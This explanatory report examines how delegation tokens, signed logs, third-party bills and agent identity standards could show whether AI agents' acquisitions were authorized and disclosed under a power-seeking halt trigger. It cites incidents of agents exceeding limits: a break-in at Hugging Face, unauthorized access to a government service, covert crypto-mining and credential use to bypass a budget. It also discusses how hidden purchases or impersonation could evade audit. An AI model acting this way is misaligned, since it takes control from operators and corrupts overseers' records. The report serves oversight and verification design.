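# Tamper-evident delegation and action logs as proof of what AI agents were authorized to do

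## What a halt trigger would ask of an agent's records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages and buying services, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would treat the conduct of such agents as a reason to stop building stronger ones. These proposals use a halt trigger, which is a condition in an agreement or law that, once met, requires developers to stop specified AI training. One proposed condition is power-seeking, in which an agent gathers resources or influence that nobody meant it to have.

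Gathering resources is also ordinary work for an agent. To test a web application, it may rent a server, open an email account and obtain a credential (a password or key) for a database. On a large job, it may start other agents, often running the same model, and split the work among them. These are all acquisitions, meaning that the agent gains money, computing power, accounts, credentials, access or copies of itself. An inspector can learn almost nothing about whether an agent sought power from seeing that it controls ten more servers on Friday than it did on Monday. Ordinary work would set off a trigger based on acquisition alone within a day of the trigger taking effect.

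### The proposed line

Two facts about each acquisition might separate the two cases. The first is whether the agent's principal, the party on whose authority it acts, authorized the acquisition. The second is whether the operator, the person or organization that runs the agent and assigns its task, learned of it. The principal and operator are often the same party, but they are different parties when, for example, a firm runs an agent on a customer's behalf.

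A halt trigger for power-seeking can rely on permissions and reports because these pass between the agent and other parties and can therefore leave evidence. Motive would be a more natural test, but nobody can infer an agent's motive from a list of its purchases. Relying on permissions and reports still has limits, since an operator may authorize far too much and a permitted acquisition may be dangerous.

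Calls to forbid AI power-seeking came before any method for detecting it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." It also rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and extends this ban to creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

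The meaning of the first sentence depends almost entirely on "unduly". Without that word, the sentence would forbid an agent to rent a server. The statement doesn't define how much power is due. Power could be undue because it is more computing power than the task needs, because the agent means to keep it after the task ends, or because it exceeds what anyone allowed. A record could plausibly settle only the last of these, because an inspector would have to argue about how much the task needs and guess at what the agent intends.

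The statement does not specify whether "approval" must come from the operator, the developer or a regulator. It also does not specify whether a person must approve each copy or may approve a whole class in advance, or whether approving a task also approves the means. These gaps matter in practice because an agent may start sub-agents, which are further agents that do parts of its job. On a literal reading, every sub-agent that runs the same model is a copy. If an operator has switched on a setting that lets the agent start sub-agents as needed, that could count as approving any number of copies or none.

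The two sentences also differ in that the power-seeking one concerns what a system does, while the self-copying one concerns what it is *able* to do. A record of past actions can show that an agent copied itself, but not that an agent lacked the ability to do so.

The disclosure half of the test has a precedent in the same document's red line on deception, which rules out systems that consistently cause designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able those systems are to cross the other red lines. An agent that acquires things and omits them from its reports could cause that kind of misjudgement, although the red line covers only designers and regulators, and the operator may be neither.

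The IDAIS statement calls for methods to put its red lines into practice before any meaningful risk of a crossing arises, and it says developers must show convincingly that their systems will stay within them. A later IDAIS text, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that developers must show this to their domestic authorities. The research organization FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing lines at a meeting the next day.

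Later lists of red lines used the same terms without defining them much more clearly. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) names "unauthorized self-replication" as a boundary that AI systems must not cross, which again raises the question of who authorizes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes loss of control among seven domains that need red lines, but cautions that the specific lines it lists did not have the full consensus of the participants. People agree much more readily on the domain than on how to word the red lines. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning a governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check as a separate problem. Claims about authorization and disclosure are one attempt to do this.

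### The four combinations

An acquisition can pass or fail each half of the test separately.

| | The operator learned of it | The operator did not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The principal authorized it** | An agent rents a server within its budget and lists the server in its report. | An agent with permission to open accounts for its task opens six and reports five. |
| **The principal did not authorize it** | An agent overruns its budget to finish a job and reports the overrun within the hour. | An agent finds an employee's credential in a file, uses it to start a copy of itself on another machine, and reports neither act. |

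The server is ordinary work. The proposals are meant to catch cases like the secret copy, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that unauthorized acquisition can happen in practice. Whoever drafts the trigger must decide whether it should cover the other two cases. The sixth account may be a trivial omission from a summary or the start of a hidden reserve. The overrun breaches a permission, but the operator knows about it and can shut the agent down.

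If the trigger fires when an acquisition is unauthorized *or* undisclosed, it catches acquisitions that meet only one of those conditions, and careless bookkeeping at a single company could stop a training run. If it fires only when an acquisition is unauthorized *and* undisclosed, an agent (or a developer that wants to keep training) can avoid it by putting a vague sentence deep in a long report. Disclosure therefore has to mean that a report of the acquisition reached the operator, with evidence of what the report said and when it arrived.

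To find that an acquisition was unauthorized and undisclosed, an inspector must also establish that no permission for it existed at the time and that no report of it arrived. A single document can refute either finding, and a developer facing a halt has a strong incentive to create one afterwards and backdate it. The inspector therefore needs some assurance that they have seen every permission and report, and that they know when each was created.

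### Who keeps the records

The main record of an agent's actions is usually written by the harness, the software that turns an AI model's text into action, rather than by the agent itself. The harness passes the model's requests to other programs (a web browser, a payment service, a cloud provider's control panel) and returns the results. It normally runs on machines that the operator controls.

A halt would stop future training by the developer, the company that trained the model. In many deployments the operator is a customer of the developer, but when an AI company runs agents in its own laboratories, it is both operator and developer. The company then grants the permission, receives the report, keeps the log and stands to lose if the log shows a violation. Outsiders therefore have little reason to trust the log, even if the company is honest.

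The host state has legal authority over the developer and can order it to hand over files. The foreign state, another party to the agreement, has no such authority and sees only what the developer and the host state choose to show it. It may also suspect the two of acting together, since the host state would lose its lead in a halt. The second IDAIS statement proposes that each state first enforce the lines at home. It also proposes incentives such as market access, and an international body that could eventually set verification standards.

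Cloud providers, banks and other sellers keep records for their own reasons, even though they are not parties to the arrangement. Those records can matter more than anything in the developer's files.

### Hashes, signatures, tokens and logs

A log is a chronological list of events. An entry might give the time, the agent, the action (rented one server at $3 an hour) and the result. A reader wants the log to have integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them, and completeness, meaning that it includes every relevant event. Cryptography protects integrity very well but does much less to ensure completeness.

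The basic tool for integrity is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length called a hash, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always yields the same hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A person who noted a log's hash on Monday can compute it again on Friday to tell whether anything in Monday's file has changed. The check works only if Monday's hash was stored where someone editing the log could not replace it too.

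A signer makes a digital signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show that the text is true. It also does not identify the person or program that signed, because a thief who has copied the key, or an agent that has gained access to it, can make signatures that pass the same check.

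A token is a short machine-readable document that a program presents when it asks for something. For example, a token might allow its holder to spend up to $4,000 with a certain cloud provider until Friday. If the issuer has signed it, the provider can verify the permission without contacting the issuer. A grant is a permission that comes from a system outside the agent's control, normally as a signed token. Agents can pass part of a permission to other agents, and the grants then form a delegation chain from a human or an organization to the agent that finally acts.

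### An agent with a $10,000 budget

These pieces can all work properly and still not answer the question, as a hypothetical case shows. An operator lets an agent spend $10,000 on cloud computing. The agent starts four sub-agents with a limit of $4,000 each, and each spends $3,500. The log and the report to the operator both show $14,000, but the cloud providers billed $17,000.

The four sub-agents spent $14,000 in total. Each kept to its own limit, and each limit was below the $10,000 available to the first agent, so an inspector who compared each sub-agent's token with its spending would find no violations. But the four limits add up to $16,000, and the operator never approved more than $10,000. So $4,000 of the logged spending was unauthorized, and the operator learned of it, assuming the report arrived.

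Identifying which $4,000 was over budget is harder. If the sub-agents worked one after another, it was the last $500 the third one spent and everything the fourth one spent. If they worked at the same time, an inspector would have to merge four sets of timestamps to find the purchase that first exceeded the budget. Even then, the fault may lie with the first agent, which set the limits, or with the software that let it set limits adding up to more than its own budget.

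The other $3,000 appears in neither the log nor the report. It may be the worst of the four combinations, unauthorized and undisclosed. Even if the sub-agents had spent their full limits, at least $1,000 of it would fall outside them. But while an agent hiding a purchase would leave this gap, so would sales tax, a billing error, a server that nobody remembered to switch off, or an outsider with a stolen credential. Hashing the log would not help, because nobody altered it; the $3,000 was never recorded there. The inspector can see the gap only because the providers kept their own records and the inspector asked for those as well as the operator's.

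### Where things stand in December 2026

No publicly known agreement in force between states contains a halt trigger for power-seeking by AI agents, so no inspector has yet had to make this judgement under one. The closest to a shared procedure is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items but uses the term AI.

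The US-China incident channel is still poorly defined. The fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The same article mentions an event that would test any definition of an incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model acquired access to non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. If the service had been Chinese, the public texts would not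 have settled whether the US was obliged to alert China.

An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either capital only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, American and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). It would matter to that decision whether a government ordered the act or an agent did it without permission. A halt trigger raises the same question, but an inquiry into a training halt could presumably spend days or weeks on the records.

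Further steps toward a binding rule have been small. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but, by Trump's account, did not discuss what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one concrete result, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule governs the use of weapons and places no condition on training.

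Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses a proposed slowdown. Company leaders, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, made commitments in September as part of it, but these do not bind states, and the American government is wary of anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, insisted after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). A halt trigger that let one country stop a training run based on its reading of a foreign company's logs would be hard to reconcile with that position. Shih and colleagues, who include researchers from both countries, describe the available verification mechanisms as unevenly developed and in need of further research and testing.

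## Fixing the claim and the decision rule before reading the records

A developer facing a halt would probably tell the inspector something like "our agents only took what they were allowed to take". Nobody can check that claim, because it doesn't specify which agents and dates it covers, who gave permission, which version of the rules applied, or whether a password found in a file counts as something taken. It also doesn't identify any record that could prove it wrong. For the agent with the $10,000 budget, the claim is true if each sub-agent's $4,000 limit counts as permission, but false if only the operator's budget does.

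Developers' public claims often share this defect. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims from 12 model creators and judged only 21% directly verifiable from the material published with them. Ambiguous wording was among the main reasons. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) graded 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports and found safety claims the least verifiable, with 26.3% well supported. Both percentages depend on the author's grading scale.

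### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which sets out what verdict follows from what evidence

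For a claim that every action met a policy, the decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. Often the breach is an absence, such as a missing permission, and the auditor must then also know that the record where it should appear is complete for the time in question. The claim is supported when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one met the policy. In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

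A record of one bad purchase can contradict a claim even if half of the other records are lost. Supporting a claim is much harder, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the audited party's own records can never be enough.

An undecidable verdict does not count as even weak support for the claim. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes a similar three-way verdict for another kind of audit, explains that if auditors reported undecided cases together with passes, a system that nobody could examine would look like one that had passed. Privacy, security and trade secrets often prevent a decision, and a foreign inspector would face all three.

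### An email case in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show how the verdicts work. A firm's agent reads and summarizes one folder of documents and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that, in March 2026, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the email goes out, and the grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

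The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's sentence. It excludes emails without attachments and allows for a person approving a batch of documents for one recipient at once. It relies on three logs, each written by a different system: the agent's log, the log of the authorization server that issues grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

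In the first state, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

In the second state, three records match for one email. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11 on March 4, and four seconds later the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the claim still lacks support because nobody has matched the rest of March's deliveries to grants.

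The third state applies to an email to a press address on March 6. The agent's chat interface logged that a user had confirmed it, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, holds no grant. The missing grant contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The user may well have wanted the email sent, but the confirmation isn't a grant, because the agent's own interface wrote it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, also forbids an agent to treat a confirmation in its local interface as sufficient authorization.

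In the fourth state, the agent's log entry for an email lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor marks the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Much smaller gaps can have the same effect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), whose method Zhao and colleagues extend, shows that leaving one required field out of a log's format can make a whole class of policies uncheckable, however many events the log contains.

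The last state is the closest to the unexplained $3,000 in the budget example. The agent's log carries valid signatures, and each entry includes a hash of the one before. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The signatures protect only the three entries, so they can't show whether the agent sent the fourth email. That email doesn't contradict the claim, because a person may have sent it from the same account. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which program sent each message.

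The case is a teaching example. Zhao and colleagues ran no agent and have not tested the method on real or seeded violations. They also leave to future work the question of responsibility when agents delegate to other agents in a chain, and the budget example has such a chain.

### Rewriting the claim for acquisitions

To put the developer's sentence into this form, someone has to decide what counts as an acquisition. One workable definition is that the agent, or a sub-agent it started, gains control of something it did not control before. This definition excludes misuse of what the agent already has. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how Alibaba's ROME agent opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The connection would count as new access, and any coins it mined would count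 as money, but the diversion would not count if the agent already had use of those processors. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) treats the misuse of resources an agent can already reach as a separate risk, called "agent resource hijacking".

Under the narrow definition, an agent could use a large cluster it already runs for its own purposes without setting off the trigger. Widening the definition to cover unapproved uses would require the inspector to find out what every machine was doing, as well as who controlled it, and records of what machines were doing are much scarcer than bills.

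Different kinds of acquisition also leave different traces. A purchase produces a bill, while a copied password may leave no trace outside the operator's machines. It therefore makes sense to write a separate claim, with its own records, for each kind. The worksheet below covers purchases of cloud computing in the budget example.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Rule T-1, version 1: each purchase must either fall within a grant that a person at the operator approved beforehand, or appear in a report that reaches the operator within 72 hours. |
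| Actions and period | Purchases of cloud computing of $100 or more by the agent and its sub-agents, November 2–8, 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the harness); grant log (an authorization server outside the agent's control); arrival times and copies of reports (the operator's mail server); itemized bills (the cloud providers); card statement (the bank that issued the only card the agents can use) |
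| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one purchase by these agents that was neither permitted nor reported in time; supported if the bills and card statement cover every purchase and each one met T-1; otherwise undecidable |

Rule T-1 requires permission *or* a report, so a purchase breaks it only if it is both unauthorized and unreported. This is the narrower of the two possible triggers for a violation.

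The $100 minimum keeps trivial purchases out of the inspection. A dollar minimum would be a mistake for credentials and access, where price is a poor guide to whether an agent exceeded its limits. In one run described in *RSIGym* (2026), the AI model Opus 5 found credentials in its working environment and used them to send requests to about 14 models, bypassing its budget. The 15 successful requests were worth about $0.06. Any plausible dollar minimum would exclude them, even though the agent had plainly bypassed its limits.

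Permissions count only if a person approved them. The first agent may divide its $10,000 among sub-agents, but the limits it sets cannot increase the total. Similarly, under Policy P-7, grants an agent obtains for itself do not count.

The inspector has to count spending over the whole life of the grant, even if the claim covers only a week of it. Otherwise, if the agents spent $7,000 in the last days of October and $7,000 in the first days of November, a check of either month alone would show spending below $10,000. A purchase counts on the day the agent gained control of the server, because the bill may come weeks later.

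The agent log has to include the price and an order number that also appears on the provider's bill. Kasselman and colleagues' minimum for audit records includes the agent, the resource, the action requested and the time, but not the price. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent rented a server, but not whether it stayed within its budget.

### How one choice changes the verdict

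To apply the rule, suppose one sub-agent worked on Monday, one worked on Tuesday, and the other two worked one after the other on Wednesday. The report listing $14,000 reached the operator on Friday. No purchase on the bills, including those behind the unexplained $3,000, was larger than $900.

The $14,000 in the log is consistent with the claim. At least $4,000 of it was over budget, but the agents made those purchases on Wednesday and the operator learned of them within 72 hours. Whether the $3,000 is also consistent depends on who spent it and when. If a sub-agent spent it on Wednesday night, after the budget had run out, the purchase was neither permitted nor reported, which contradicts the claim. If a sub-agent spent it on Monday, the budget still had room, and the only effect is that more of Wednesday's reported spending was over the limit. If an employee spent it, the claim doesn't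 cover it. The verdict is undecidable because the providers' record of which credential placed each order, and when, is missing.

| Change to the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Nobody can yet tell who spent the $3,000, or when. |
| Reports must arrive within 24 hours | Contradicted | Wednesday's over-budget purchases reached the operator on Friday. |
| Reports must arrive within 24 hours, but each sub-agent's $4,000 limit counts as permission | Undecidable | Every logged purchase was within a limit, which leaves the $3,000. |
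| Purchases must be permitted *and* reported | Contradicted | The log itself shows $4,000 above the budget. |
| The minimum is $1,000 per purchase | Supported | No purchase was that large, so none is in scope. |

The last row shows how a trigger can miss overspending. The agents spent at least $14,000 against a budget of $10,000, but the claim is still supported because small purchases fell below the minimum. Adding up each day's purchases before applying the minimum would include most of the spending.

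If the bills and card statement were removed from the list of records, the verdict would still be undecidable, but for a worse reason. The inspector could not rule out an unlogged purchase and would never learn about the $3,000.

A reasonable negotiator could defend several of these versions. A party that has already read the records could pick the one that gives the verdict it wants, so the parties have to choose before reading them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points to a similar principle in American administrative law, where courts review an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. Some technical audits already work this way. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which audits AI research agents, the prospective decisions follow the failure rules as they stood before the run.

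### What the method borrows from financial auditing

Accountants have long had to judge an organization largely from its own books. Under *ISAE 3000*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), practitioners may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and they expect to be able to obtain the evidence they need. The practitioner and client agree on the terms in advance. The practitioner may not accept a change to those terms without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If sufficient evidence is unavailable, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

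Auditors also test separately for occurrence (whether recorded events happened) and completeness (whether the books include every event they should). The accountancy body ACCA explains in a guide for students that the two tests run in opposite directions. To test whether sales occurred, an auditor picks entries in the ledger and looks for the invoices and customer orders behind them. To test completeness, the auditor starts from customer orders and checks that each sale reached the ledger.

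For the budget example, the inspector would trace each purchase in the agent log to a provider's bill, and then trace each item on the bills back to the log. The first check finds nothing wrong, because the providers did bill the $14,000 in the log. The second check finds the $3,000 that was billed but not logged. An inspector who verified only the log's entries would miss it, even if every entry were correct.

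A halt inspector should also ask the cloud providers for the bills rather than accept the developer's copies. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly. If the company passes on electronic records from an outside source, the auditor must test either whether the company modified them or its controls over handling them.

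Zhao and colleagues borrow only part of this practice, leaving out materiality (how large an error must be to matter), sampling and the auditor's independence. A halt trigger needs a materiality threshold, which in the worksheet is the $100 minimum. Sampling would be risky when a single hidden purchase can decide the verdict. Independence is harder to arrange between states than in ordinary auditing, since each state has an interest in the result.

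## Identifying the agent and the party it acts for

In the budget example, explaining the $3,000 missing from the agent log may depend on the cloud providers' records of which credential was used for each order. Suppose the providers share those records, and they show the same API key for every order. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use an account. The first agent, its four sub-agents and two engineers who set up the account all had this key, so the inspector can tell which customer owes the money but not whether an agent spent it.

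### What the identifier has to pick out

People use "the agent" loosely for several different things, and a record may name any of them.

| The record names | The inspector learns | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whose training a halt would stop | Which of its many runs placed the order |
| The harness | Which program sent the request | Which model it was using, and for what task |
| The instance (one run, with its own task and history) | Which run to compare with the grants and reports | Who assigned the task |
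| The operator | Who should have received a report | Whether an agent or an employee acted |
| The person who delegated the task | Whose permission to look for | Whether that person knew of the purchase |

For one person using one chatbot, identifying the model and identifying the instance hardly differ. The distinction matters when a company runs thousands of instances of one model. Most instances last seconds or minutes and some last days, according to Lombardo's *Assembly Required*. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that instances of the same model can also behave differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. The model's name is therefore little help in identifying who rented a particular server. The instance's name may not identify the model either, since a harness can use a cheap model for routine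 steps and a stronger one for planning.

In a halt inquiry, the inspector must connect several rows of the table, tracing the purchase to an instance, the instance to the principal whose permission it needed, and the instance to the model whose developer would have to stop training.

### How the IETF draft identifies an agent

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. In practice, the workload is the harness, which calls the model as a separate service, so the identity belongs to the running harness rather than the model.

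In the budget example, the operator's identity system would give a sub-agent exactly one identifier when it starts. The identifier is a name that is unique within a trust domain (the systems that rely on the same identity authority). It has to stay the same for the life of that identity, because permissions and audit records refer to it. The name alone doesn't prove the sub-agent's identity, since any program could send it.

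Before issuing a credential, the identity system checks the program and its environment. It may check whether anyone has altered the software, examine the configuration and the machine's location, or request evidence from the hardware. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to each deployment, and their list of possible evidence includes the operator's own assertions. A foreign inspector who sees a valid credential would need to ask what the issuer checked, because the issuer may have relied only on the operator's word.

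If the program passes, it receives a short-lived credential that ties the program's identifier to a public key and states an expiry time. The program keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign its request when it orders a server. The provider checks the issuer's signature on the credential, the expiry time and the signature on the request. A thief who copied only the credential could not sign a new request. The signed request can also name its intended recipient and expire quickly, which makes a captured copy hard to reuse. However, the JWT-SVID, one of the formats the draft lists, is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it until it expires.

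Before its credential expires, the agent requests a new one, and the system can repeat its checks. An agent that fails them loses access when the old credential expires, even if nobody revokes it. The system has to issue and renew credentials automatically, since no administrator could approve thousands of instances that each run for a minute.

The language model must never have access to the credentials. It can output a request to rent a server, and the harness then adds the proof of identity. An attacker who hides instructions in text that the model reads, which is called prompt injection, then can't make the model reveal a key, because the model never received it. The rule would also have mattered in the run where Opus 5 found credentials in its working environment and used them to bypass its budget. But an agent that can run commands on the harness's machine might still find the key there.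 Hardware that prevents a key from being copied would help, but the draft makes it optional.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Such a key usually works for a long time and is hard to replace, and it doesn't identify its user or require proof that the user holds a separate private key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, gives similar reasons and adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman's co-author Lombardo, who works at Amazon's cloud business, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads sign in without static keys.

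The draft by Kasselman and colleagues mostly combines existing standards, because they saw what Lombardo calls "an assembly gap" rather than missing technology. An IETF working group on workload identity adopted the draft in September 2026, and it continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System). The group now controls revisions to the text, but the draft is not yet a standard, and no company has to follow it.

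### IDs for AI systems and NIST's approach

Chan and colleagues assign an ID to each instance of an AI system. They define an instance roughly as one chat session, consisting of a context window (the text the model is working from) and the user who began it. The ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes, such as safety documentation, past incidents and the IDs of the instances that created it or that it created. The identifier has a part shared by all instances of the system and a part unique to each instance. The shared part should change when the underlying model changes, so the ID contains information about the model that an IETF identifier need not include.

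In the budget example, an inspector could use the links between instances to trace an order to a sub-agent, and from there to the first agent, which set the spending limits. Chan and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which a user's agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls, and investigators follow the links back to the user. But a user can easily break the links by copying the text of an old session into a new one, and the company running the system may not notice. The proposal also doesn't settle how to identify systems that users run themselves.

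A provider that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that its stated author wrote it, and that it belongs to the instance making the request. Existing encryption and signature methods can help with all three. The provider must also trust the author, a problem Chan and colleagues set aside. This problem is central for a halt trigger, because the author would often be the company under inspection. The IETF approach has the same weakness when the operator runs its own trust domain and can name its agents as it likes.

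A separate Internet-Draft, IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), would let competing registrars issue identities and would give the highest trust tier to identities anchored in hardware. Outside registrars would make it harder for an operator to invent or reassign names later. But they could not force the operator to register every agent, and a foreign state might not trust a registrar in the developer's country.

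NIST has concentrated on agents inside organizations. In February, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how an enterprise should identify agents and what metadata those agents need. In an August post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), Galluzzo reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. For enterprises, the post points to some of the same standards as the IETF draft. Galluzzo also promised a follow-up on design principles, which appeared in October as Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

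The NIST project does not aim to identify outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. A developer's agents fall into that category for a foreign inspector. The problem is unsolved even within the US government. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

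### When the record names the wrong party

Current practice is well behind these designs. According to Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, organizations typically run agents as if they were human users, shared service accounts or ordinary programs. A shared account has the same problem as the single API key, where the bill names an account that several agents and people can use.

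When an agent uses a person's login, which is called impersonation, it can leave a misleading record because the record names only the person. Under delegation, the agent acts under its own name with the person's permission, and the record can name both. The IETF draft supports delegation by identifying the agent and the user in separate fields of the token that carries the permission, and it requires audit records to include both.

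NIST describes how people let agents impersonate them for convenience, by giving agents their passwords or running agents on their own computers under their own accounts. An agent can also ask for a password partway through a task, although the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, warns against using its request feature for sensitive information. NIST expects impersonation to continue at consumer services, which have little control over how customers' agents identify themselves, unless the secure method is also the easy one.

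Impersonation could reverse the verdict in the budget example. Suppose a sub-agent spent the $3,000 on Wednesday night, contradicting the developer's claim, but used an engineer's login. The engineer's name would then appear in the provider's record. An inspector who relied on that record would exclude the purchase as an employee's and could find the claim supported. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could also blame an engineer for an agent's purchase, and the record would support that account.

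Sub-agents can be impossible to tell apart even when nobody shares a password. If a harness runs all four inside one program, the identity system may treat them as a single workload and issue one credential. The bills would then show one buyer, and the inspector could not tell which sub-agent had exceeded its $4,000 limit. The IETF draft's rule of one identifier per agent doesn't settle whether each running copy counts as a separate agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting discussed the difference between identifying software and identifying one instance of it. A halt trigger would require each sub-agent that can acquire something to have its own identifier and a link to its parent.

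Stealing a credential is itself an unauthorized acquisition, and anything the thief then acquires with it appears under the victim's name. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can use the credential, and tying it to a private key means the thief must also steal the key or gain use of it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on keeping access tokens from attackers. The issuer may also be a weak point. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) notes that IDs that depend on certificate authorities inherit those authorities' security flaws. It also warns that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations, and advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. An inspector would therefore want the harness's record of the task and the provider's record of where the request came from before attributing a purchase to an agent.

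### Which model made the decision

Even if nobody has stolen the key, the signature on a request doesn't show what prompted the request. The harness may have sent it because the model's output called for a new server, because a programmer wrote a rule to add servers when traffic rises, or because an engineer typed the command. The model may also have changed since the identity system last checked the program.

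The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to signatures of its current code and model, and checking those signatures at every critical operation. This would work best where the operator has the model's files on its own machines. A signature on a file identifies the file, but doesn't prove that the model in it produced a particular output. When another company runs the model, the harness receives only the model's replies and must rely on that company to report which model wrote them. Hardware attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, could partly address this problem.

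If an agent used models from two developers and the record named the wrong developer, the trigger would halt the wrong company's training, which could be expensive.

### The privacy objection

An identifier that lets an inspector follow an agent from one provider to another also lets others follow the person behind it. Flanagan argues that this could reveal more than web tracking does, because an agent's instructions include a person's aims and constraints. An airline might learn from web tracking that someone looked at flights, but the agent's instructions might show that the traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Chan and colleagues add that a government could force a company to reveal which user is behind an ID.

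One reply is that a service often doesn't need the person's name. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove it has authority for an action without showing who gave it. Chan and colleagues suggest revealing sensitive attributes only to certain parties, and requiring IDs mainly where agents can have large effects, such as big financial transactions. Kasselman and colleagues recommend minimizing personal information in tokens and logging a token's hash instead of the whole token. They also forbid exposing a user's identity to unrelated services.

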